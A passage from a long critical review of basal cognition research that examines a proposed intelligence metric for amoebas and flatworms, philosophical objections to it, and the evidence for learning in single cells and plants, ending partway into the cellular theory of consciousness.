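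They also require the random search to obey the same physical constraints as the real system. If rolling uphill without a push counts as physically impossible, a random marble can only roll down too, and K falls to 0. So the marble scores 0 if we count gravity as a constraint and 2 if we treat it as the marble's way of searching. The same choice arises for living things. An amoeba's internal chemistry makes it push out bulges on the side where the signal is stronger, and the person building the model decides whether to treat this as a constraint on the search or as the amoeba's way of searching.

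A better test would include an obstacle. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives the example of a dog that sees what it wants across a fence and has to move away from it to get around the fence. A marble can't do this, because it stops in the first dent it reaches. Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition of intelligence also mentions reaching goals despite unforeseen obstacles. But neither of their calculations includes an obstacle of this kind, so the amoeba's result of 2.2 doesn't show that an amoeba would be any better than a marble at getting out of a dent.

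### How firm is the flatworm's score?

The flatworm's 21 depends mostly on two assumptions, that ten genes have to change and that only one combination of ten works. Nobody has measured either. Repeating the calculation with different assumptions gives very different results:

| Assumption | Approximate K |
|---|---|
| Ten of 2,700 genes must change, and one combination works | 21 |
| Five of 2,700 genes must change | 9 |
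| Twenty of 2,700 genes must change | 44 |
| Ten of 132 genes must change | 8 |
| Ten of 2,700 genes must change, and a million combinations work | 15 |
| Ten of 2,700 genes must change, and one combination in three million works | 0 |

The last row is easy to check. If 100,000 stem cells each try a new combination every 30 hours, they test about three million combinations in 37 days. If one in three million works, random search would take about as long as the worm did.

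The figure of 132 comes from a follow-up experiment. In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six intact worms that had never been in it, and found 132 genes whose activity differed. They point out that the 2019 experiment had not controlled for changes that come with regrowing any head. Their own comparison included six worms that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water, and 42 of the 132 genes had changed in those worms too. Without these 42, K would be about 6. The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because the later one sequenced whole worms and could have missed changes confined to the head, but it is hard to keep treating 21 as a minimum.

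A more serious possibility is that the worm doesn't search at all. It might have a general reaction to failing ion channels or to toxic metals that happens to work against barium. It could have evolved this reaction without ever meeting barium, so the argument in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* doesn't rule it out. The calculation would still give 21, because it uses only the time the worm took. Most of those 37 days may be how long it takes to grow a head under bad conditions. A fixed reaction would also change only a small share of genes, which Chis-Ciure and Levin take as a sign of a targeted search.

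The follow-up gives some support to this explanation. If each worm had found its own way to cope, the 12 worms' patterns of gene activity should have varied. Ten shared one pattern, and the other two may have shared a second, though Kapsetaki and colleagues caution that two worms are too few to be sure. The genes that were more active in the larger group than in the smaller one included some for coping with heavy metals such as copper and cadmium. On the other hand, most of the 132 genes had not changed in worms that regrew in plain water, so the response to barium is more than ordinary regeneration. Worms that all searched for the same single solution would also end up alike.

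Sequencing a worm's gene activity kills it, so nobody can follow one worm from start to finish, but researchers could sequence different worms on successive days. If the worms search by trial and error, they should differ from each other early on and become more alike later, whereas a fixed reaction should look much the same in all of them throughout. If the reaction is fixed, the worm would be like Chollet's chess program, with a skill it didn't acquire in its own lifetime. The worm's skill would have come from natural selection.

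Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as the random search it uses for comparison, and they see it as an advantage that people using their method must state their assumptions. This does allow anyone to redo the calculation above. But the choice of assumptions can move the flatworm's score by more than 40 points, so it makes little sense to say that the flatworm is 19 powers of ten more intelligent than the amoeba.

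### Adams: cognition needs representations that can be wrong

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks that biologists are speaking metaphorically when they say that plants and bacteria learn or decide. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, quote his comparison of plants to a garage door that stops closing when a sensor detects something in the way. Some plants fold their leaves when the temperature drops and open them when it rises. Adams says that information controls the leaves as it controls the door, "but the plant thinks not, cognizes not".

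Adams holds that real cognition involves representations with three features. They are about something, as Anna's thought that her glass contains water is about the glass. They present what they are about in a particular way, so Anna can think of the liquid as water without thinking of it as H₂O. They can also be wrong, as Anna's thought is if the glass contains gin.

Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with another experiment on flatworms. Normally, when researchers cut off a planarian's head and tail, the middle piece grows one new head and one new tail. All its cells carry small voltages, and the pattern of these voltages along the body helps determine which end grows the head. Levin's group changed this pattern with a drug that lets ions through cell membranes. The treated worms still had one head and looked normal, and genes typical of heads were active only at the head end. But when the researchers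 cut them, the worms grew two heads. These worms kept producing two-headed worms when researchers cut them again in plain water, although no one had changed their genes. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, briefly blocking the channels between neighbouring cells has the same effect, which persists long after the drug has left the worm's tissues.

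The treatment doesn't work every time. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, found that a brief electrical disturbance produced two-headed and normal worms in a constant ratio, but whether a given piece became two-headed or normal was random.

A one-headed worm can therefore carry a stored pattern for two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin call this pattern a memory and a representation because it corresponds to the body the worm would build if injured, not the one it has. They say regenerating tissue can also misread such patterns and build the wrong thing, which they compare to an error of perception.

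This answers part of the objection. The pattern is about something, in the sense that it specifies a body that doesn't exist yet, and a garage door stores nothing of the kind. It is less clear that the pattern can be wrong. A two-head pattern in a one-headed worm functions as an instruction for later, so it doesn't misdescribe the worm. Adams himself draws a similar distinction in a letter published in Inference's *Shining a Light on Cognition*, between beliefs, which represent how the world is, and intentions, which are there to change it. The worm's pattern is more like an intention. It is also a bit like a thermostat dial, which someone can set to 25 degrees in a 20-degree room and which stays there until someone turns it back. The experiment also doesn't show that the worm can represent one thing in two different ways, as Anna can with water and H₂O.

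Segundo-Ortin and Calvo question whether cognition needs representations at all. The leaves of the Mediterranean plant *Lavatera cretica* turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and they keep doing so for several days without sunlight. Adams says that this would be cognitive anticipation only if the plant represented the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that he has assumed what he needs to show, since some theories of cognition don't use representations. They want to establish whether plants anticipate before asking what mechanism explains it.

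Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also argue that plants are more flexible than garage doors. In one experiment, researchers divided the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when it held enough for them to live on, and more in the variable pot when it didn't, since the variable pot at least offered a chance of something better. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that when plants combine several signals, they might only be following a simple rule, such as letting one strong signal override another. They think that researchers should find out whether this is so, and that Adams rules out plant cognition too early. They seem right, because if a definition of cognition requires representations, no amount of flexible behaviour could count as evidence by itself, and Adams would need a separate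 argument for the definition.

### Figdor: similar functions in unrelated organisms

The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to how the basal cognition research programme compares species, though she does not want to reserve cognition for humans or for animals with brains. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) quotes one of the programme's definitions of decision-making: the ability to combine information from several sources and act on it, usually in pursuit of a goal. A bacterium, an oak and a judge can all do this, but they may not share an ability in the sense that matters to evolutionary biology.

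Figdor (2024) explains in *Individuating Cognitive Characters* that biologists count both a human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk as canine teeth because of where they sit in the jaw and how they develop, even though they look nothing alike and have different uses. Biologists don't use similar function to decide that two species share a trait. Figdor calls a trait that species can share a "character" and its form in one species a "phenotype". Species can also share a gene without sharing the trait it helps build. Mammals and flies inherited the gene *Pax-6* from a common ancestor, and it plays a key role in building the eyes of both, but their eyes evolved separately. So even if bacteria and neurons share some ancient molecular machinery, bacteria may not have the abilities that this machinery supports in animals.

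If basal cognition is a claim about characters, it means that bacteria, plants and people all have the same basic cognitive abilities, and that these survived the changes from simple to complex cells and from single cells to large bodies. Figdor finds this implausible, though not impossible, because those changes affected organisms' behavior so much. She says her argument doesn't show that basal cognition is false. She suggests starting from abilities that scientists understand better and working backwards, which might show that cognition first appeared during or after the Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal evolution that began around 540 million years ago.

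Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which tools work for predicting and controlling it, and that different observers may find different descriptions useful. They add that their five-part description takes account of an organism's particular history and materials, because researchers have to fill in its constraints and time limits from measurements. This helps to show that they aren't assigning functions at will, but it doesn't answer Figdor's question of whether the amoeba and the flatworm have the same ability. And if calling a system cognitive only means that the description is useful, the programme's claim is much weaker than its slogans suggest.

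Even so, Figdor's objection weakens claim C less than it weakens other conclusions people want to draw from basal cognition. Bats and bees both fly, though their wings evolved separately and no common ancestor of theirs could fly. If anything that reaches goals efficiently or by varied means counts as intelligent, then amoebas and people can both be intelligent even if their abilities evolved separately. Her argument does undermine any inference from how an amoeba finds food to how human intelligence works or where it came from.

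### From two species to every living thing

Two species are a small sample of life, but Chis-Ciure and Levin think the evidence justifies extending their conclusions more widely. They are probably right if the standard of intelligence is low enough. An organism that did no better than chance at finding food, repairing damage and keeping its chemistry in balance would not last long, so every living thing should have a K above zero on some problem.

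They anticipate the complaint that this is obvious and that putting it in mathematical terms adds little. They reply that a measured score can be compared with others and can turn out to be wrong. For this to work, researchers would have to agree on the problem space before they measure anything, and the flatworm calculation shows how much can change when they don't. Oest, in *Life–Mind Continuity*, suggests a more modest reading of the claim by Lyon and her colleagues that simple organisms and people lie on one continuum of information processing. He treats it as a guide for research, to be revised as results come in.

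Requiring every organism to learn would set a higher standard, and the evidence that all organisms meet it is weaker. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues that found clear limits to associative learning in single-celled organisms and some results that others could not replicate.

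## Learning experiments on single cells and plants

If intelligence requires learning, all living things can be intelligent only if they all learn. Biologists have looked for learning in single cells and plants for more than a century, and their results range from well supported to discredited.

*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) defines learning broadly as a persistent and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour caused by its past encounters. Most experiments test for one of two kinds. In habituation, an organism responds less and less to a repeated harmless stimulus, as people who move next to a railway stop waking up for the trains. In associative learning, it learns that one event predicts another, as when a dog salivates at a bell because it has learned that food follows.

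Other things can look like learning. An organism might stop responding because it is exhausted, so a good habituation experiment ends with a different or stronger stimulus, which an exhausted organism would also ignore. In an experiment on association, the organism might have become more active or jumpy. To rule this out, experimenters need a control group that experiences the same events, but not paired with each other.

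The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* describes how Julia Notar trained brittle stars, which are relatives of starfish. The animals usually hide behind their tank filters. She fed eight of them during a daily half hour of darkness and another eight in the light, a few hours after the darkness ended. After two weeks, the first group came out soon after the lights went off, while the second group mostly stayed hidden. Both groups had experienced darkness and food, but darkness predicted food only for the first group. Brittle stars have neurons but no brain. It is harder to show that anything without neurons can learn in this way.

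### A bacterium's memory of the last few seconds

*E. coli*, the bacterium whose chemotaxis biologists understand best, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. The sugar level at its front is almost the same as at its back, so it compares the level now with the level a moment ago. This requires a memory, which consists of small chemical marks on the cell's receptors, the proteins that detect sugar and other substances. Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025), in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*, put the number of receptors at about 10,000 per cell. The mechanism works as follows:

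1. A receptor with no sugar attached keeps a neighbouring enzyme active.
2. The active enzyme adds phosphate to a small messenger protein, which drifts to the motors that turn the cell's tail-like filaments. The messenger makes the motors reverse, the filaments fly apart, and the cell tumbles.
3. When sugar attaches to the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active. Less of the messenger reaches the motors, so the cell tumbles less often and keeps going in the same direction.
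4. Meanwhile, a second enzyme steadily attaches methyl groups (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) to the receptors. Methyl groups make a receptor more active, which offsets the effect of the sugar.
5. A third enzyme removes methyl groups, and it works faster when the receptors are more active.

The sugar on the receptors therefore reflects the present, and the methyl groups reflect the recent past. When sugar rises, the receptors go quiet at once, but the methyl groups take some seconds to catch up. In that interval the cell swims on. Biologists often simplify the last two steps to one equation:

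$$\frac{dm}{dt} = R - B\,a$$

- m is the average number of methyl groups on a receptor, and dm/dt is how fast that number changes.
- R is the rate at which the second enzyme adds them.
- a is the activity of the receptors.
- B is how strongly that activity speeds up their removal.

The number of methyl groups stops changing only when activity, a, equals R divided by B. If R is 1 and B is 3, for example, activity settles at one third. A sudden rise in sugar might push activity down to zero, and methyl groups would then accumulate until activity returned to one third. Since the ratio doesn't include the sugar level, the cell returns to the same rate of tumbling whether sugar is scarce or plentiful, which keeps it sensitive to the next change.

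In the 1980s, the biophysicist Howard Berg and his colleagues measured how far back this memory goes by giving cells brief pulses of an attractive chemical. The cells compared roughly the last second with the three seconds before it. A much longer memory would help little, because a typical run lasts only about a second before the cell changes direction.

Ken Cheng, a biologist at Macquarie University, considers this use of information enough for cognition, even in organisms that cannot learn. It counts as memory but hardly as learning, because the rule that links sugar to tumbling stays the same.

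Bacteria also retain the effects of past conditions for much longer. The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Georgia Tech, who gave identical pulses of food to *E. coli* with different histories. Bacteria that had lived through alternating periods of plentiful and scarce food adapted to the new food far faster than bacteria from a stable environment. According to Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*, such memories last across generations. This fits the broad definition of learning, but the mechanism could be fairly simple. Bacteria that have been through shortages may keep more of the proteins they need for growth and share them with their daughter cells. A stricter test would compare bacteria that had received the same total amount of food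 in different patterns.

Natural selection can also give bacteria a response that looks learned. Nesin and Chandrankunnel describe how *E. coli*, which lives in the warm, airless gut, responds to a rise in temperature by switching on genes for life without oxygen, even while oxygen is still present. An individual bacterium need not have experienced warmth and lack of oxygen together, because the response evolved in its ancestors.

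Behaviour in mazes can also look cleverer than it is. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020), a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites experiments by Tweedy and colleagues in which social amoebas and human cancer cells navigated around corners and through mazes to reach a chemical that attracts them. The cells broke down the chemical in front of them as they moved, then followed the altered gradient towards its source. They needed no map or memory of the route. Solving a maze is therefore poor evidence of learning unless the cell improves with practice.

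### Escalating responses in *Stentor*

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped single cell, visible to the naked eye, that anchors itself to debris in ponds and draws in food with beating hairs called cilia. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when someone keeps squirting an irritating powder at *Stentor roeseli*, it bends away, then changes the beat of its cilia, then contracts, and finally lets go and swims off.

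Reynierse and Walsh failed to reproduce this in 1967, and most specialists stopped believing it. But the pair had used *Stentor coeruleus*, which much prefers swimming, because they could not get *Stentor roeseli*. Their cells swam off soon after the powder arrived. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with *S. roeseli* and filmed it. Jennings's powder rarely worked for them, so they used tiny plastic beads in a solution that contained sodium azide.

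Few cells went through the whole series, but the combined results showed a clear order. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first. Of the 44 cells that contracted and also showed one of the milder responses, 40 showed the milder response first, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

The result has some weak points, most of which Dexter and colleagues acknowledge. Sodium azide is poisonous and may have built up around the cells over several pulses, so the cells might have reacted more strongly because the irritation was growing. The experimenters also chose when to give each pulse by watching the cell, and they did not set aside time to observe each cell undisturbed. They partly made up for the lack of undisturbed observation by checking the footage from before the first pulse. They saw any of the four behaviours in only 10 of 70 cases, and nine of those were the milder kinds.

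Their most surprising result was that after each contraction, a cell was about as likely to detach as to stay, however many times it had already contracted. Half the cells would remain after one contraction, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. A cell that was learning that contraction doesn't work should become more likely to leave each time. So this last step, the part of the behaviour that Dexter and colleagues measured most precisely, shows no effect of past attempts.

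They call the series a form of decision-making, distinct from both habituation and conditioning, which seems right. *Stentor roeseli* has several ways of escaping irritation and usually tries those that take less effort first, so it meets William James's definition of intelligence, though not one that requires learning.

### Habituation in cells

*Stentor coeruleus*, the species that spoiled the 1967 experiment, provides much better evidence of learning. It contracts into a ball when something taps its dish, and cannot feed while contracted. If the taps continue, it stops contracting. Exhaustion can't explain this, because cells that ignore a gentle tap still contract when the tap is harder or when a light shines on them.

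*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, by researchers at Harvard, reports the largest experiment of this kind. A machine tapped each dish 60 times, left it alone for one to five hours, and tapped it another 60 times. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart. The experiment tested 100 cells at each of 12 combinations of tap interval and rest length, giving 144,000 records of whether a cell contracted. When the taps were a minute apart and the rest lasted an hour, a typical cell's probability of contracting halved after about 11 taps in the first round and after 36 per cent fewer in the second.

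Animals also relearn faster when they are habituated again. In a cell, faster relearning would mean that something remains after responsiveness has returned. However, the cells had not fully recovered after an hour, so they may have only seemed to relearn faster because they started partway through. The Harvard researchers compared how quickly the response was falling at moments when it was equally strong in the two rounds. If incomplete recovery were the whole explanation, the two rates should have matched, but they didn't. One of the paper's reviewers, who had found faster relearning in earlier experiments but had suspected incomplete recovery, calls the new result "very strong and important". The result suggests that a single cell has at least two memories, one that suppresses the response and another that speeds up relearning.

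Nobody has fully explained how the cell stores either of them. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, gave cells two drugs that stop them from making new proteins. Such drugs usually impair lasting memory in animals, but *Stentor* habituated faster. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, explains that the cell seems to store the memory by tagging proteins it already has. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) stresses that this machinery resembles that of neurons and says the results suggest that learning may be a fundamental feature of life. That claim goes well beyond what an experiment on one species can show, and the drugs' unexpected effect suggests that *Stentor* and animals form memories at least partly in different ways.

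The slime mould *Physarum* also habituates. Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour reported in 2016 that they made slime moulds cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid but which were harmless at the concentrations used. The slime moulds were slow to cross these bridges at first, but after several days they crossed almost as readily as those on plain bridges. After two days without the substance, they were reluctant again. Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not just become less sensitive in general.

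*Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* calls it fascinating that slime moulds can pass on what they have learned by fusing with each other. In the original experiments, untrained slime moulds readily crossed salty bridges after being fused for long enough with ones habituated to salt. In 2019 Dussutour's group offered a possible explanation. Slime moulds took up sodium during training and kept it, even through a month of dormancy. Untrained slime moulds also behaved as if they had been trained after the researchers made them absorb sodium for two hours.

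The slime mould's memory of salt may therefore be the salt itself. This would make the transfer easier to explain, since two cells that fuse also mix their contents. The result can still count as learning, because the broad definition covers lasting changes in behaviour, whatever the memory consists of.

Students remember more if they spread out their revision than if they cram. In 2024, Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues found a similar effect in two lines of human cells growing in dishes, one from kidney tissue and one from a nerve-tissue tumour. They had engineered the cells to produce a light-emitting protein whenever a gene switch involved in animal memory was on. Four three-minute pulses of a chemical, ten minutes apart, produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than one continuous 12-minute pulse. The advantage of spacing disappeared when the researchers blocked either of two proteins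 that animals need to form memories.

This shows that ordinary cells can distinguish between patterns of stimulation with the same total length. That ability is a component of learning, and cells of many kinds might use it for other purposes. The experiment doesn't show an organism adapting its behaviour, though, because the cells' only response was a glow that the researchers had built in, and the glow didn't help the cells cope with the chemical.

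### The dispute over association in single cells

*Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, eats bacteria. Beatrice Gelber, a psychologist who began this work as a graduate student at Indiana University, asked whether it could learn that a wire meant food. In experiments published in 1952, she repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of *Paramecium* for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria every third time. When she later put in a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before the training. Cells that had received no training or had met only clean wires showed no such change.

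Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, thought the hungry cells had learned nothing and gathered near the wire because bacteria remained in the water there. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the water between trials, and Jensen replied that her stirring was too gentle. Katz and Deterline then repeated the experiment and got the same effect, but it disappeared after they stirred the dish vigorously. They concluded that leftover bacteria had attracted the cells.

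Gershman and colleagues offer another explanation. Vigorous stirring spreads food all over the dish, so the wire no longer predicts where the food is. Animals stop responding to a signal if food is just as common without it, and *Paramecium* might do the same. This is possible, but in the animal experiments they have in mind, the unsignalled food or shocks usually come many times during training, whereas these cells were stirred once and then tested. A third possibility is that the stirring disturbed the cells, much as even a well-trained rat, in the psychologist James McConnell's comparison, might refuse to run a maze if someone had just shaken it.

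Gelber's best evidence may be that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark. Leftover bacteria should attract cells even in the dark, but cells that had learned to recognise the wire by its effect on the light would need the light. She also found that the response lasted at least three hours after training when the trials were spread out, but not when they were close together. Gershman and colleagues conclude that her experiments, though limited, were convincing. In The Scientist's *Can single cells learn*, Gershman says that the criticism persisted because it fitted what people already believed about single cells.

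Hennessey and colleagues reported in 1979 that *Paramecium* learned to avoid a vibration that came before an electric shock, and retained this for up to 24 hours. As a necessary control, they gave some cells vibrations and shocks at unrelated times, and those cells did not learn. Gershman and colleagues describe the other experiments with shocks and heat as inconsistent, and give changes in the water's chemistry as one rival explanation.

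Experiments on escape from narrow tubes now provide little evidence that single cells learn the way out. *Paramecium* and *Stentor* both get faster at escaping, but according to Scientific American, *Stentor* improves only if the tube is vertical. In 1994, Hinkle and Wood found that this was because the cells swam downwards more often with practice, even when the only exit was at the top.

The Transmitter reports a stronger result from 2021, with three species of amoeba. In an electric field, amoebas naturally move towards one electrode, the cathode. The researchers placed attractive food chemicals at the other electrode, and the amoebas began to go there. Trained amoebas still went there when the field was on without the food chemicals. Cheng calls it probably the best study of its kind, because the cells went against their natural tendency. This helps rule out the possibility that training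 only made the cells more active, since they would then have moved faster towards the cathode.

The newest claim, again about *Stentor coeruleus*, comes from an experiment by Gershman's group that Refractor describes in *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*. The group gave the cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, then the response gradually faded. The fading could be habituation. The rise could mean that the cells had learned to expect the strong tap, but they might also have become more sensitive to any tap after several strong ones. Testing cells with the same taps at unrelated times would show which explanation is right, but Refractor mentions no such group.

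Scientists disagree about how to interpret these experiments. Mallatt and colleagues wrote in 2020 that cells are capable only of non-associative learning, such as habituation. Loy and colleagues likewise emphasised limits and failed replications in their 2021 review. Chris Reid, who studies slime moulds, says that *Physarum* has not yet shown convincing signs of associative learning, although it habituates and solves mazes.

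Failures in this field are hard to interpret, because even animals with neurons can fail these experiments. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, published in 2026, reports that two species of flatworm, which have neurons and a simple brain, failed to learn in both old and new versions of the standard experiments. In one version, 18 worms received a faint ultraviolet light followed by a shock, and they responded to the light no more at the end of training than at the start. A cell may fail such a test because the experiment used the wrong signal or reward.

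### Mimosa, peas and the Venus flytrap

*Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when something touches or shakes it. Folding may protect the leaves, but it also reduces the light they collect. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported dropping potted mimosas about 15 centimetres onto foam, 60 times in a row. The leaves folded at first, but some plants began to leave them open after only a few drops. These plants still folded their leaves when the researchers shook them. Plants grown in dim light, which lose more by folding, habituated faster. Some plants still left their leaves open when the researchers dropped them again four weeks later.

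The psychologist Robert Biegler objected that the mimosa experiment had not ruled out fatigue or dulled sensors. A shake might be a stronger stimulus than a drop, and a tired leaf might still respond to it. Fatigue does not easily explain a difference that lasts four weeks, although repeated folding could also change how the leaves grow or work. Researchers could test these explanations by habituating some plants to drops and others to equally strong shakes, then giving each group the other stimulus. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (Greenleaf, 2025) describes follow-up studies of the mimosa as replications that support the original result.

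The claim that plants learn by association depends heavily on one experiment. In a study reported in 2016, Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings at the bottom of small Y-shaped tubes. For three days, a fan blew down one arm of the Y before a blue light came on, in the same arm for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. The researchers then tested trained seedlings with the fan alone. About two in three grew into the arm where the fan predicted the light would appear. Seedlings tested without the fan grew into the arm where the light had last been.

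The design was good because the group trained with fan and light in opposite arms had to grow away from the fan, so a simple tendency to grow towards moving air could not explain both results. But Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more seedlings and found no sign that the fan influenced trained plants. He also scored the results without knowing which training each plant had received, so hoping for a particular result could not bias how he judged unclear cases.

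Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. They may be right, since peas are sensitive to small differences in light, but somebody outside the original group needs to reproduce a result this surprising. The one positive experiment was smaller and less well protected against bias than the one negative experiment, so it is reasonable to conclude that nobody has yet shown that peas learn by association.

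The Venus flytrap's behaviour is much less controversial. A single touch to one of the trap's trigger hairs produces an electrical signal but no movement. If a second touch follows within about half a minute, the trap snaps shut. Needing two touches keeps the plant from closing on a raindrop. As the trapped insect struggles, it keeps touching the hairs, and the trap responds by making digestive enzymes and preparing to absorb the insect's nutrients. In 2016 Jennifer Böhm and colleagues described this as counting.

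The flytrap seems to count touches through the calcium level in the trap's cells. The first touch raises the level, which then slowly falls. A second touch that comes soon enough adds to what is left and takes the total past a threshold. Mallatt and colleagues note that electrical signals can follow each other more quickly in the flytrap than in most plant tissue, which helps it act fast. The flytrap has a memory, as the bacterium does, but these experiments show no sign that it learns, since it treats its tenth insect the same way as its first.

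### If equations can learn

Several recent studies have found learning in equations that describe chemical reactions, without using living cells. Despite its title, Ellipse's *Single cells are capable of learning* reports a project that used computer models to work out how a cell could habituate. Pesheva's *How Cells Habituate* describes the same work for Harvard Medical School.

A model of habituation can be simple. Suppose a cell contains a counter that goes up by 1 at every tap and loses half its value before the next. The cell contracts only if the counter is below 0.8 when a tap arrives. The counter stands at 0 for the first tap, 0.5 for the second, 0.75 for the third and 0.875 for the fourth, so the cell contracts three times and then stops. During a rest the counter drains, and the cell contracts again at the next tap. If the taps come half as often, the counter loses three-quarters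 of its value between them and never exceeds a third when a tap arrives, so the cell keeps contracting.

The flytrap also keeps a running total, but a high enough total makes it act rather than stop responding. A doorbell with a cheap chip could follow either rule. Once the counter had drained completely, it would hold no trace of the first round, so it would not relearn faster. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* concludes that *Stentor* also needs a second memory, which makes faster relearning a more demanding test than habituation alone.

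Researchers have also conditioned simulated networks of genes, in which each gene's activity raises or lowers that of others according to fixed equations. The experimenter picks one gene as the response, a second that already triggers it (the "food"), and a third that does not (the "bell"). After the experimenter has stimulated the second and third together, the third can sometimes trigger the response on its own. The stimulation moves the network into a different stable pattern of activity, where it stays, without changing the equations. Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin reported in 2025 that after such training, models of real gene networks tended to score higher on a measure of how far the whole network's behaviour exceeds what its parts account for separately.

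These results make learning in cells more believable, because they show that learning needs no special organ. Any cell with the right interacting genes could have the capacity to learn. But the results are not evidence that any cell uses this capacity. The models may have the wrong reaction rates, and a real cell is much noisier and uses the same genes for other things.

These experiments also raise a problem for anyone who treats learning as a sign of intelligence. An equation on paper does nothing, but a computer that runs it, takes in signals and changes its responses has passed the same test as the cell. Someone who defines intelligence by function can't dismiss the computer for being made of silicon. They can either accept that the computer has learned something very simple or set a harder test for both the computer and the cell.

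A harder test seems better. Gershman and colleagues point out that conditioning in animals involves more than linking two events that happen together. Animals drop a link that no longer holds, and they take account of how often the food comes without the bell. An experimenter could also pair signals arbitrarily, including ones that the organism's ancestors could never have met together. A network that has only flipped from one stable state to another would probably fail some of these tests. We don't yet know how a *Paramecium* or an amoeba would do on all of them.

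### How strong the evidence is

In the table below, "well established" means that several experiments agree and that the obvious alternatives don't explain the result.

| Finding | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria compare present and recent levels of a chemical | Well established | Biologists know the mechanism step by step |
| Flytraps respond to the number and timing of touches | Well established | The behaviour is easy to repeat, and calcium explains the timing |
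| *Stentor coeruleus* habituates and relearns faster | Well established | Large samples, several studies, and tests against fatigue and incomplete recovery |
| *Physarum* habituates | Well supported | The effect is specific to each substance and fades with rest |
| *Stentor roeseli* escalates its responses | Well supported, but not as learning | Clear order, though the irritant may have built up |
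| Human cells respond more to spaced pulses | Well supported, but not as learned behaviour | Clear result in two cell lines, with an engineered response |
| Mimosa habituates | Probable | Long retention and supportive follow-ups, with some doubt about fatigue |
| *Paramecium* and amoebas learn by association | Contested | Some good positive results, too few independent repeats |
| *Stentor coeruleus* learns by association | Too early to judge | A new result that could reflect greater sensitivity |
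| Peas learn by association | Failed its replication | A larger experiment with blind scoring found nothing |
| Cells learn the way out of a tube | Failed as evidence of association | *Stentor* swims down even when the exit is at the top |

A well-designed repeat of the amoeba or *Paramecium* experiments would require no new technology and could quickly change the evidence on whether single cells learn. Two or three laboratories would need to agree on the procedure in advance, include cells that receive the signal and the reward at unrelated times, and have someone score the results without knowing which treatment each cell received.

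Even the best results cover only a small part of life. Researchers chose *Stentor*, *Physarum* and the mimosa because their behaviour is easy to see. *Stentor* and *Physarum* are unusually large cells, and the mimosa, unlike most plants, has leaves that move fast enough to watch. If habituation counts as learning, then organisms in several distant branches of life learn without neurons. It would not be surprising if many others did too, but no one has tested this prediction in the millions of species it covers.

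## The claim that every living cell is conscious

Some researchers who credit bacteria with learning also think bacteria are conscious. Their best-known theory is the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC), which the psychologist Arthur Reber proposed in the 1990s and later developed with František Baluška, William Miller and Predrag Slijepcevic. In *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023), Reber, Miller and colleagues hold the full form of biopsychism, the view that all living organisms, and only living organisms, are conscious and self-aware and have experiences that feel good or bad.

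The theory did not originally cover every living cell. Reber says it began with a caterpillar on his basil plant that seemed to be choosing where to bite next. *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind* (Reber, 2016) took it as an axiom that any organism has the foundations of a mind if it has flexible cell walls, is sensitive to its surroundings and can move around. Reber left out plants and fungi because their cell walls are rigid and they cannot move around by themselves. In 2018 he was agnostic about plants, and by 2023 he and his co-authors thought that plant consciousness followed from the theory.

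### The argument

The 2023 version runs roughly as follows:

1. Bacteria learn, remember, find their way and make decisions.
2. Unfeeling mechanisms could not plausibly account for this, because a separate mechanism would have had to evolve for each ability.
3. Nobody has shown how neurons could create feeling in animals whose ancestors had none.
4. Evolution seldom discards a trait that works, and all present life descends from the first cells.
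5. Therefore sentience began with life, and every living thing has it.

The point about separate mechanisms is a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who credits simple organisms with "competence without comprehension". Reber and his co-authors find it inconceivable that a cluster of "dumb" mechanisms could do everything bacteria do.

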